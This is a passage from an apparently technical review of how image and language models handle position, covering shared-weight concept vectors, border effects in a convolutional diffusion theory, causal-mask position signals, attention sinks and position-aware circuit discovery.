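They give two arguments for this. Separate weights need more training data, because the classifier has to learn the concept separately at each position. Separate weights can also pick up more spurious correlations, meaning features that often accompany the concept but aren't part of it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) similarly warns that a concept's score includes the contribution of correlated concepts. Location can be one of these. If most striped images have their stripes on the left, a vector with separate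 weights can learn "left" along with "stripes".

To test how much ordinary concept vectors rely on such correlations, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a vector for horses on a late layer of ResNet-50 and collected images that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second vector to separate these false positives from other images without horses. Across 148 concepts, the second vectors were trained without any examples of the real concept, yet they recognized it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary vectors. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

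They also compared separate and shared weights directly, using 50 images that contain each concept and 50 that don't. The classifier vector is the usual kind of concept vector. The pattern vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, and the segmentation vector is trained to match outlines of the object. The last column gives the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from cells inside the object.

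| Vector and weights | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, separate | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Classifier, shared | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Pattern, separate | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Pattern, shared | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Segmentation, separate | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Segmentation, shared | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

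Shared weights were better in every comparison except one. The exception was the fraction of evidence inside the object for segmentation vectors, where the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. All the vectors with shared weights were also less sensitive to mirroring the image.

This is good evidence that shared weights work better with 100 training images. The evidence that they reduce spurious correlations is weaker. Replacing the backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the classifier vectors by 27.8 percentage points with separate weights and by 27.7 points with shared weights, so both relied on the background to nearly the same extent. The small improvement in the last column better supports the claim that sharing weights reduces spurious correlations. None of these tests moved an object to a place where it hadn't appeared in training.

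Shared weights don't remove border effects from the activations. For buildings and some other concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped the evidence at each cell and often found a bright spot in an upper corner of the image. They suspect that the spot helps detect outdoor scenes, perhaps through the sky, but a sky detector should respond to the entire sky. Shared weights made the spot less common but didn't eliminate it. A vector with shared weights can't give a corner extra weight, so the activations there must be different. They suspect zero padding but didn't test this by changing the padding.

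Research on networks that play Sokoban more directly supports sharing weights. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a box will next leave a given square, and in which direction. A probe with only 160 weights, shared across all squares, predicted this far better from the network's activations than from the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to its input improved its predictions very little, so the network stores this part of its plan at the square concerned.

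Taufeeque and colleagues used shared probes on boards larger than any in training, which include new positions. On ordinary boards, the probes agreed with the network's original output layers on 77.9% of moves in validation levels. On a series of long zigzag levels, the network with these probes solved every board up to 15 × 15 squares but failed from 16 × 16 on. It may have failed because it couldn't plan that far ahead, rather than because the probes stopped working.

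### Fitting and comparing both kinds

An analyst can test which assumption holds by fitting both kinds of vector to the same images. The positive examples should show the concept at known places, and the negative examples should show other objects at the same places, so that neither location nor the outline of a pasted object distinguishes the two sets. The training images should never show the concept in one region, which preferably includes part of the border. The analyst then tests both kinds of vector on new examples inside and outside that region.

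The vector with separate weights needs enough training images for its accuracy in the familiar region to level off. Otherwise it may do worse because it has more weights to learn. Even with plenty of data, it cannot learn useful weights for cells that never responded to the concept, so its failure in the new region is weak evidence about the network. The shared vector's performance there is more informative.

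| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| The shared vector works equally well in both regions, and the separate one only in the familiar region | The layer represents the concept similarly in both regions. Shared weights are appropriate. |
| The shared vector does worse in the new region | The layer probably represents the concept differently there. Results need to be reported by position. |
| The separate vector is clearly better in the familiar region, even with ample data | The best direction for the concept varies between cells, or the images still contain a clue from location. |
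| Both vectors work in the new region | The concept affects cells far from the object, as it can in deep layers, or both vectors use a cue that isn't tied to location. |
| Both vectors fail in the familiar region | The layer has no usable linear direction for the concept, or there are too few examples. |

To interpret the spatial norm, the analyst should refit the separate vector with the concept spread evenly over all positions, vary both the concept images and the random images between runs, and average the resulting vectors. A flat norm with a large shared part supports using one set of weights. A flat norm with a small shared part means the weights differ from cell to cell, because of either position or remaining noise. If the norm is uneven despite balanced images, and the pattern persists as more images are added, the layer itself is probably uneven. Changing the padding can then show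 whether the border is responsible.

To see how the output uses the concept, which neither the accuracies nor the norm shows, the analyst can use the shared weights α to calculate g[p] · α at each cell. Keeping the results separate prevents opposite effects from cancelling. The analyst then shifts the activations, as in the test above, and repeats the calculation. If the pattern of sensitivities moves with the content and keeps its values, the later layers respond to the concept in the same way in the places tested. If the values change, the class score depends on where the concept is, and a single TCAV score for the class will be wrong for some of those places.

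## Image diffusion models: an explanation that had to account for borders

Explanations of whole networks can depend on a symmetry assumption, as can analyses of single channels or concepts. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli use a diffusion model's training images to predict directly which images it will produce. They assume that the network is translation equivariant and local (each output pixel depends only on the patch of the input around it). Zero padding breaks the equivariance, so they derived a second version of the theory that accounts for borders.

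### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each training image x₀ with random noise ε:

x = a · x₀ + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1.

When a is close to 1, the image is almost clean, and when a is 0, only noise remains. The network receives x and the noise level, and learns to predict ε. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, each using the network's prediction.

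These steps follow the score function, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density of noisy images. It gives the direction in which to change every pixel to make the noisy image more probable. Dividing the network's noise prediction by −b gives an estimate of the score function.

For a finite set of training images x₁, x₂, …, the exact score has a simple formula:

s(x) = Σ_i w_i · (a · x_i − x) / b²

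w_i = exp(−‖x − a · x_i‖² / 2b²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − a · x_j‖² / 2b²)

Each term pulls x toward one training image, and the weight w_i is the probability that x is a noisy version of training image i. As x gets closer to one of them, that image's growing weight strengthens its pull, so the process ends with an exact copy. A network that learned the score perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models also produce new images, so they must learn something other than the exact score.

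### Three sets of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli derived the approximation to the score with the smallest squared error that a local network can achieve, with and without equivariance. The formula looks much like the exact one, but it applies to each pixel p separately and compares patches instead of whole images:

s(x)[p] = Σ_{u in D(p)} w_u · (a · u₀ − x[p]) / b²

w_u = exp(−‖x⟨p⟩ − a · u‖² / 2b²) / Σ_{v in D(p)} exp(−‖x⟨p⟩ − a · v‖² / 2b²)

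Here x⟨p⟩ is the noisy patch centred on p, u is a training patch and u₀ is its centre pixel. D(p) is the set of training patches that the formula compares with x⟨p⟩. The three versions of the theory differ only in D(p).

| Version | Training patches in D(p) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Patches from every position, wrapping around at the edges | Locality and exact equivariance |
| Border-matched | Patches that overlap the padding in the same way as the patch at p | Locality and shared weights with zero padding |
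| Exact-location | Patches centred on p | Locality only |

The paper's names for these are the equivariant local score machine, its boundary-broken variant and the local score machine.

A noisy pixel is almost never exactly zero, so when an image is zero-padded, zeros in a patch can only be padding. The best estimate therefore uses only training patches that overlap the padding in the same way.

In all three versions, distant pixels can match patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch in D(p) that is closest to the patch around that pixel. With 3 × 3 patches and only two training images, one all black and one all white, this condition allows any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

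### An interior, an edge and a corner patch

Suppose the only training image is a 5 × 5 black square (0) with a white bar (1) running from top to bottom, and the patches are 3 × 3:

```
0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
```

Nine patches lie entirely inside the image. Three cross only the top edge, and one covers the top-left corner. At the start of generation, a is 0 and every patch in D(p) has the same weight. The estimate of the clean pixel is then the average of the patches' centre pixels:

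| Pixel | Pooled | Border-matched | Exact-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior (row 3, column 2) | 5/25 = 0.20 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 1 |
| Top edge (row 1, column 2) | 5/25 = 0.20 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1 |
| Corner (row 1, column 1) | 5/25 = 0.20 | 0/1 = 0 | 0 |

The pooled estimate is the same at every location. In the corner, the border-matched and exact-location estimates agree because only one training patch overlaps the padding in the same way.

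With less noise, the content of the patch matters more. Let a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, and suppose that the patch around an interior pixel equals 0.8 times a vertical bar through its middle. Of the nine interior training patches, three have the bar in the middle, three have it on the left and three are empty. Their squared distances from the noisy patch are 0, 3.84 and 1.92, so their weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.005 : 0.07. The border-matched estimate of the centre pixel is 1/1.075 = 0.93, almost white.

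This calculation is the same in columns 2, 3 and 4, so the border-matched version can draw the bar in any of them. It can also draw bars in columns 2 and 4 together, since every pixel still matches its closest training patch. But it can't draw a bar in column 1 or 5, because all the training patches on the left and right edges have black centres. The pooled version can draw the bar in any column, while the exact-location version can draw it only in column 2.

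### Predictions for trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, a small ResNet and a U-Net. They left out normalization layers, which could have carried information beyond the receptive field. The training sets were handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and faces (CelebA).

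For each setting, they gave a trained network and the theory the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², where 1 means perfect agreement. The last column is for the exact score, which only reproduces training images.

| Dataset | Network | Padding | Pooled | Border-matched | Exact-location | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
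| MNIST | ResNet | Zero | – | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | ResNet | Circular | 0.77 | – | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | U-Net | Zero | – | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | Zero | – | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | Zero | – | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | Zero | – | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | Circular | 0.94 | – | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | Zero | – | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
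| CelebA | ResNet | Zero | – | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | Zero | – | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The theory's predictions of individual images are impressive, but they aren't entirely independent of the networks. At each noise level, Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size that best matched the network's predictions. The patches start large and shrink to 3 × 3 in the last steps. The results also depend on the number of steps. The networks took 150 steps and the theory took 20. When the networks also took 20, most scores fell, by up to 0.10, and the paper doesn't explain why.

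The table can't show how much accuracy the border correction adds, because it has no pooled scores for networks with zero padding. The images show the border's effect more clearly. ResNets trained on MNIST with circular padding produced textures more than separate digits, as did the pooled version of the theory. With zero padding, both the network and the border-matched version of the theory produced recognizable digits. Every MNIST digit has a dark margin, and the border indicates where that margin belongs, as it does for the black outer columns in the toy example. Changing the padding thus had the same effect on the networks and the theory, which is better evidence for the role of the border than a high r² alone.

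The versions differ less for U-Nets than for ResNets. On the three datasets other than CelebA, the border-matched version beats the exact-location version by 0.05 to 0.12 for ResNets with zero padding but by at most 0.03 for U-Nets. Patch size may explain this. The ResNet's receptive field is 17 pixels wide, and the images are about 32. For a 17 × 17 patch in a 32 × 32 image, the padding determines the exact location of a quarter of the pixels, only the distance to one side for half of them, and nothing for the remaining quarter. Once a patch is at least 33 pixels wide, the padding determines every pixel's location, and the two versions are identical. The U-Net's receptive field is wide enough for this, and early in the process its best-fitting patches were larger than the ResNet's.

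On faces, the exact-location version predicted the U-Net's output better than the border-matched version (scores of 0.90 and 0.85). The U-Net's faces were also more structured than the ResNet's. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that the U-Net uses the distant border to locate each pixel, because eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same places throughout CelebA. This explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of scores. Training the same U-Net on faces with circular padding would test it, since the exact-location version should lose its advantage if the explanation is right.

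The theory also explains some familiar mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the theory often predicted the same errors from the same noise. In the late steps, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a patch around one leg doesn't show how many other legs there are. The two-bar image in the toy example is the same kind of error.

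### Attention layers

Many image generators also have attention layers, which let every part of an image influence every other part and so violate the theory's locality assumption. Kamb and Ganguli compared the border-matched version with a published U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² was 0.77, versus 0.48 for the exact score. Most commonly, the network seemed to turn the theory's mosaic into a coherent object, often with a smoother background.

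The exact-location version also scored 0.77, so the comparison doesn't show how this network treats position. In *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to a convolutional network with attention. They predicted that attention makes distant parts of an image consistent with one another and tested this on an artificial dataset.

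### A dispute over locality

The main objection to the theory is that locality may come from the training images rather than from convolution. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured which input pixels affect a given output pixel. On CIFAR-10, they found similar local patterns in a U-Net and in a transformer, whose attention layers can use the whole image. They then added a faint W in a random colour to every training image. U-Nets trained on these images relied on pixels throughout the W, including distant ones.

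A U-Net's receptive field can cover the whole image, so the architecture alone can't explain why the network uses only a tiny patch in the last steps. The ResNet's architecture, however, does limit its receptive field to 17 pixels. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, also found that several architectures tend to rely on local information.

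Equivariance depends on the training images too. In a network trained on centred faces, Lukoianov and colleagues found that the pattern of relevant pixels was different for a pixel near the left eye than for one near the middle of the image. Their predictor uses correlations in the training images to calculate a set of relevant pixels for each pixel, and compares that set only with the same location in those images. Pooling comparisons over shifted locations didn't improve the predictions. This agrees with the CelebA result for the U-Net, where knowing the exact location helped.

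They then compared several methods of predicting a U-Net's images, including a Wiener filter, which is the best linear method of removing noise:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's theory | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' predictor | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

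The scores for Kamb and Ganguli's theory are much lower than in the original paper. The researchers trained a different U-Net and used ten steps for both the network and the theory. Their r² can also be negative, so it isn't a squared correlation, and the two papers may measure agreement differently.

Borders could be another reason. Lukoianov and colleagues' formula for the theory pools patches over all shifts, with no restriction near the border. If their code did the same, they tested the pooled version on networks that may need the border-matched one. This should matter most on MNIST, because its images have dark margins. Rerunning the comparison with all three versions of the theory would settle this.

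### Later theories and their treatment of borders

*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* applies the pooled formula to tasks such as removing blur and filling in missing parts of an image. Its predictions matched the outputs of three kinds of network to about 25 decibels or better, a typical error of at most 6% of the range of pixel values. In the theory, images wrap around at the edges, so it has no equivalent of the border-matched version.

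The paper also shows that an equivariant network doesn't guarantee equivariant results for the whole task. If the missing part of a photograph is always in the same place in the frame, shifting the scene changes which content is missing, so the restored image may differ by more than a shift.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to data made of separate symbols. For models that replace random symbols with other symbols, locality and equivariance again give an exact formula. For models that hide symbols behind a mask, these two assumptions and the equations for the generation process don't determine how the model generalizes.

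Other researchers explain how diffusion models produce new images without relying on the architecture. Chen (2026), in *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, argues that networks learn a smoothed version of the score, which leads them to interpolate between training images. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats the two kinds of explanation as compatible, because the architecture determines which functions a network can represent and training selects one of them. Smoothing alone doesn't explain why changing the padding turns digits into textures, so an account of these networks still has to include the effect of the border.

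*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the same problem more cautiously. Its theory assumes a local and symmetric system, but the paper acknowledges that its small U-Net, which has zero padding, strides and GroupNorm, is not guaranteed to be exactly equivariant or strictly local. It therefore compares the theory with the trained network only qualitatively, and makes numerical claims only where it has checked the assumptions.

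## Language models: attention and circuits averaged over token positions

Texts also have borders, since the first token has nothing before it. A language model can use this to detect absolute position even if it processes every token with the same weights. The effect is strongest near the beginning of the text, which matters for research on circuits because many of its test prompts are shorter than 25 tokens.

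### Shared weights and relative positions

A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token and updates it at each layer. Each layer's MLP processes every token separately, while its attention heads move information between tokens. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes a typical design, in which weights may differ between layers and heads but are the same at every position.

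An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's activations. The query of token t and the key of token s give a score ℓ[t, s], which the head converts into an attention weight:

a[t, s] = exp(ℓ[t, s]) / Z[t], with Z[t] = Σ_{u ≤ t} exp(ℓ[t, u]).

The head's output at t is the average of the values, weighted by a[t, s]. The average includes only positions up to t because the causal mask prevents a token from attending to later ones.

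Older models such as GPT-2 add a learned vector for each absolute position to the input. Most newer models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) calls the dominant approach. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair rotates by 10° per token, a query at position 5 turns by 50° and a key at position 3 by 30°. At positions 105 and 103, the angles are 1,050° and 1,030°. The attention score depends only on the content of the query and key and on the difference between their angles, which is 20° in both cases.

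A model with RoPE would treat a passage the same way wherever it appears if the text had no beginning, just as a convolution is exactly equivariant on a grid without edges. But a real text has a first token, so the number of terms in Z[t] grows with position, from one at the first token to a thousand at the thousandth.

### Position from the causal mask alone

Researchers first noticed that language models can learn token positions on their own when they studied models with no position signal. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) covers models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. These models predicted text almost as well as ordinary ones, and the researchers could recover each token's approximate position from the activations. Transformers trained to fill in missing words, which attend in both directions, did not learn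 position this way. The researchers therefore suspected that the position information came from the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones.

Later work supports this. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found position information even in a randomly initialized, frozen transformer, so training isn't necessary for it to appear. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) traces this information to the similarity between the activations of nearby tokens.

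Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, proved that the mask can produce such a pattern in a transformer with no learned weights, MLPs or position signal. In the simplest case, the input vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, so no two tokens have anything in common. In the first layer, each token mixes in a little of every earlier token. The first token has nothing to mix in, the second has one other token, and so on. After rescaling to length 1, the formulas in the proof give these scores in the second layer:

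| Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | 0.154 | – | – |
| Token 3 | 0.132 | 0.151 | – |
| Token 4 | 0.116 | 0.133 | 0.145 |

Within each row, nearer keys have higher scores, much as with an ordinary position signal. But the last entry in each row is the score for a pair of neighbouring tokens, and this score falls from 0.154 to 0.151 to 0.145 as the pair moves through the text. A purely relative code would give all three pairs the same score.

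These differences are tiny. Kim, Liu and colleagues found a much stronger pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a position signal, and they attribute it to the learned weights. They also found that the mask distorts RoPE's relative pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

Because of the mask, early tokens contribute to the activations of all later ones, and their influence accumulates over many layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* shows that this accumulation favours earlier positions and competes with position signals that favour nearby ones.

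### Dilution

Kenealy and Mozer (2025) measured how much attention depends on absolute position in a small Gemma 3 model, using windows of 1,024 tokens. The query's absolute position explained about 27% of the variance in the log attention weights. The share was the same at initialization.

Much of this could come from dilution. If a key is at position t, counted from zero, and the query is Δt tokens later, the query can attend to t + Δt + 1 tokens. Uniform attention, which Kenealy and Mozer use as a baseline, gives each token a weight of 1/(t + Δt + 1). That weight falls from 1/10 with ten visible tokens to 1/100 with a hundred, even if the key and its distance from the query stay the same.

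The logarithm shows where the query's position can enter:

log a[t, s] = ℓ[t, s] − log Z[t].

Dilution affects only Z[t], which is the same for all keys of a query, so it can't make a head attend to one key more than another. A change in the scores ℓ would be more serious for an interpreter, because it could change what the head attends to.

The 27% combines the two without showing how much each contributes. Under uniform attention, the variance of the log weights is about 0.25 if every query-key pair in the window counts once. That is 27% of a total variance of about 0.93, so if the actual total is much larger, uniform dilution can't account for the whole share. The match with the untrained model suggests that the architecture is the source, but the shares would also match if training increased the effect and the total variance by the same factor.

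Adding log(t + Δt + 1) to each log weight and repeating the analysis would remove the baseline for heads that spread their attention widely, but it would overcorrect for heads that attend locally. Suppose a head's score falls by 1 with each token of distance. Then Z is 1 for the first token, 1.37 for the second and 1.57 for the fifth, and it levels off at about 1.58. Dilution barely increases after the first few tokens, so the correction would create a dependence on position. Analysing the scores before the softmax avoids this problem.

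The head's function determines whether dilution changes what the model computes. In the table, an averaging head gives all tokens the same score. A search head gives one matching token a score of 5 and the rest 0. The last column adds a first token with a score of 7.

| Visible tokens | Averaging head, weight per token | Search head, weight of the match | Search head with a high-scoring first token |
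|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The averaging head still outputs an average of the text, so the falling weights are harmless by themselves. The search head finds the same match in short and long texts, but the match supplies 94% of its output in a short text and only 13% in a long one, so later layers receive a much weaker signal in the long text. A high-scoring first token makes the weight of the match less sensitive to length, but also makes it small at every length.

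There is evidence that dilution affects real models and isn't just an artifact of the measurement. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) reports that attention outputs in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B vary less as texts get longer. Normalizing the outputs helped models handle longer inputs on two tasks, finding a maximum and looking up entries in a dictionary. *Scale-invariant attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) reports that transforming the attention scores according to position improved validation loss. Neither result shows how much of the 27% matters.

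Shift tests can't easily separate the effects of dilution from those of content. To move a passage to a later position, an analyst has to put other text before it, and that text adds visible tokens and has its own meaning. Using several unrelated pieces of filler is therefore best.

### The first few tokens

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) predicted each head's attention scores from the distance between query and key, with a separate free value for every distance. They then added absolute positions and measured how much more of the variance this explained. The average gain was only 0.014 to 0.018 in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, but one Mistral head reached 0.24. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave almost the same average gain as natural text, so typical document openings don't explain it.

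The effect is concentrated at the start. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-3B in texts of 256 tokens, with the first token at position 0:

| Query position | With causal mask | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears without the mask to the changing number of terms in Z, and the rest to position information in the activations. The first explanation doesn't fit their measure. Z is computed from the scores, so a layer's Z can't affect that layer's own scores. It can affect only the scores of later layers, by changing the activations they receive, which makes the two parts hard to separate. Removing the mask also puts the model in a state it never encountered in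 training, as they acknowledge.

Their estimates of how much each cause contributes also disagree. In Mistral, 12% of the average effect remained without the mask, but in the breakdown by layer, about half or more remained in every layer. The effect's concentration near the beginning is more reliable than these estimates. They also didn't test whether the effect changes the model's output.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its activations at every layer depend only on that token. Llama and Mistral place the same start marker before every text, and Ruscio and colleagues found that its activations were identical across eight prompts and about 14 times as large as those of typical tokens. The marker is a fixed reference point at the start of the text, much as zero padding is at the edge of an image.

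Many heads give the first token a large share of their attention, which makes it an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations: heads may attend to the sink when no other token is relevant, or the model may store information there for later. In either case, averaging a head's attention over all tokens can make the head seem to specialize in the start of the text when it is mostly idle.

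It is less clear whether a sink depends on the start marker or on the first position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker to position 8, the sink moved with it in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral. Replacing the marker with an uncommon token nearly eliminated the sink in Llama-3.2-1B. They conclude that the sink depends on the token. But after the move, position 0 still received an average attention of 0.59 in one Llama head, and Qwen, which has no marker, forms a sink at whatever token comes first.

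In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) studied sinks that form at the first position regardless of the token there. Their experiments suggest that the causal mask produces these sinks by making the first token attend only to itself, so that its output contains no values from other tokens. The two sets of results are compatible if either a familiar marker or a lack of earlier tokens can produce a sink, and if the relative importance of each depends on the model.

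### Positional kernels

A positional kernel describes how a head would distribute its attention if every token had the same content. Analysts have calculated these kernels for GPT-2 Small by splitting each key into a content part and a position part. They average the keys at each position over about 500 texts, calculate a query's attention scores against these averages, and apply the softmax.

This assumes that the content part has the same average at every position, which is a form of equivariance. The resulting kernels are local, slowly decaying or nearly uniform, and the local ones move with the query, as they would in an equivariant head. The finding isn't entirely circular, because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and these vectors could have produced a different kernel at each one.

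The method would still miss any interaction between content and position, because averaging removes it. The measure of a kernel's width also excludes about the first five tokens, where Ruscio and colleagues found the strongest dependence on position in other models. A uniform kernel is still subject to dilution.

### One score for a connection at all positions

Circuit discovery usually compares a prompt with a counterfactual version. In one standard task, the prompt describes Mary and John going to a store and John giving a drink to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt uses other names. To test a connection between two components, an analyst replaces the value it carries with the one from the counterfactual prompt and measures the change in a metric M, such as the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

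GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and testing each one requires a separate run. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

g = (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M,

where z_u and z*_u are the outputs of u for the original and counterfactual prompts, and ∇_v M describes how M responds to small changes in the input of v.

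This gives a score at every token, which automatic methods commonly add up. The table shows three imaginary connections in a text of four tokens:

| Connection | Scores at the four tokens | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, −5, 0, 0 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

The order is C, B, A when ranked by the plain sum, and A, B, C when ranked by the largest effect at any token. A has a low sum because its two strong effects have opposite signs and cancel. Summing absolute values prevents this cancellation, but C still ranks above B because C's many weak effects add up to more than B's single strong one.

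Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John by comparing the top 1% of connections under different ways of combining the scores. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the list, and ranking by total size instead of largest size changed 17.5%. Repeating the method on different sets of examples changed less than 4%, so sampling noise doesn't explain most of the difference.

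### Position-aware circuits

Haklay and colleagues score each connection separately at each token. They also treat attention between two tokens as a set of connections, because a head at one position can receive information from any earlier position. To score one of these, they replace a single query, key or value with its counterfactual version, recalculate the head's output and multiply the change by the gradient of M. This captures the direct effect of the softmax and approximates only what happens afterward.

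The number of possible connections grows to an average of about 590,000 for GPT-2 Small on this task and 26 million for Llama-3-8B. The method builds the circuit starting from the model's output at the last token. At each step, it adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the existing circuit.

To combine scores across examples, we need to know which tokens correspond. Tokens can be matched by position in prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model has to continue with a later year, because every example has the same number of tokens. Other texts differ in length, so Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides each text into labelled spans in a fixed order. For example, the span labelled "subject" can be "war" in one text and "Black Plague" in another. The method adds up the scores within each span, averages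 these sums over the examples and builds one circuit for the spans.

A language model can write the schema and apply it. It did better when the researchers also marked the tokens that most affected the studied model's output. For the year task, the schema written with these marks separated the century of the first year from its last two digits, as human researchers had done. The schema written without them put all four digits in one span, and small circuits based on it were less faithful.

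The main test was how often a circuit predicted the same token as the full model when the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than ordinary ones. On the year task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit must include each selected connection at every position. The smaller circuit is still useful to an interpreter because it also shows at which positions each connection matters.

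Schemas don't remove cancellation entirely. The method adds signed scores within each span and averages them over examples, so opposite effects can cancel within a long span, just as they can over a whole text. The spans must also come in the same order in every example, so prompts that name John before Mary need a separate analysis from those that name Mary first.

A translation-equivariant model can contain a position-aware circuit, so finding one isn't evidence of broken translation symmetry. A connection may matter only at the second "John" because that token repeats a name, and an equivariant model could treat the repeated name the same way wherever it appeared. When all prompts share a fixed layout, tokens with the same role always have the same absolute position. An analyst could separate role from position by putting unrelated text before the prompt and checking whether the important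 connections stay with the same roles.

Analysts can also choose the positions by hand. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for subject-verb agreement. It uses fixed sentence patterns and scores heads at the token where the model predicts the verb, and neurons at other relevant tokens. This avoids cancellation between positions but can miss connections at tokens the analyst didn't expect to matter.

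### A task where position made little difference

Averaging over positions doesn't always change the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) examined circuits for copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each prompt, five tokens are followed by a target token and ten others. The five tokens then appear again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, plus a mixed control. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, but each worked almost as well on the other bands' prompts as on its own.

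The original analysis used one decision per connection, so it could have missed cases where bands use the same connection at different token positions. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated a score for every connection at every token and compared the bands by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The similarities between bands ranged from 0.949 to 0.982 with positions kept separate, and from 0.948 to 0.987 after summing over positions. Summing cancelled between 7% and 13% of the scores' total magnitude.

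The agreement is unsurprising for this task. The original and counterfactual prompts differ only in their last five tokens, so all earlier scores are zero. The final token accounts for 64% to 74% of the total score size. When most of the effect occurs at one position, summing over positions loses little information, as with the maze agent's channel 121, whose high values were confined to the area around the mouse.

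The bands still differed slightly. For connections that two circuits shared, the researchers compared how the scores were spread over the five tokens. The average similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 within a band and 0.978 to 0.990 between bands, and the gap was statistically significant in all five models.

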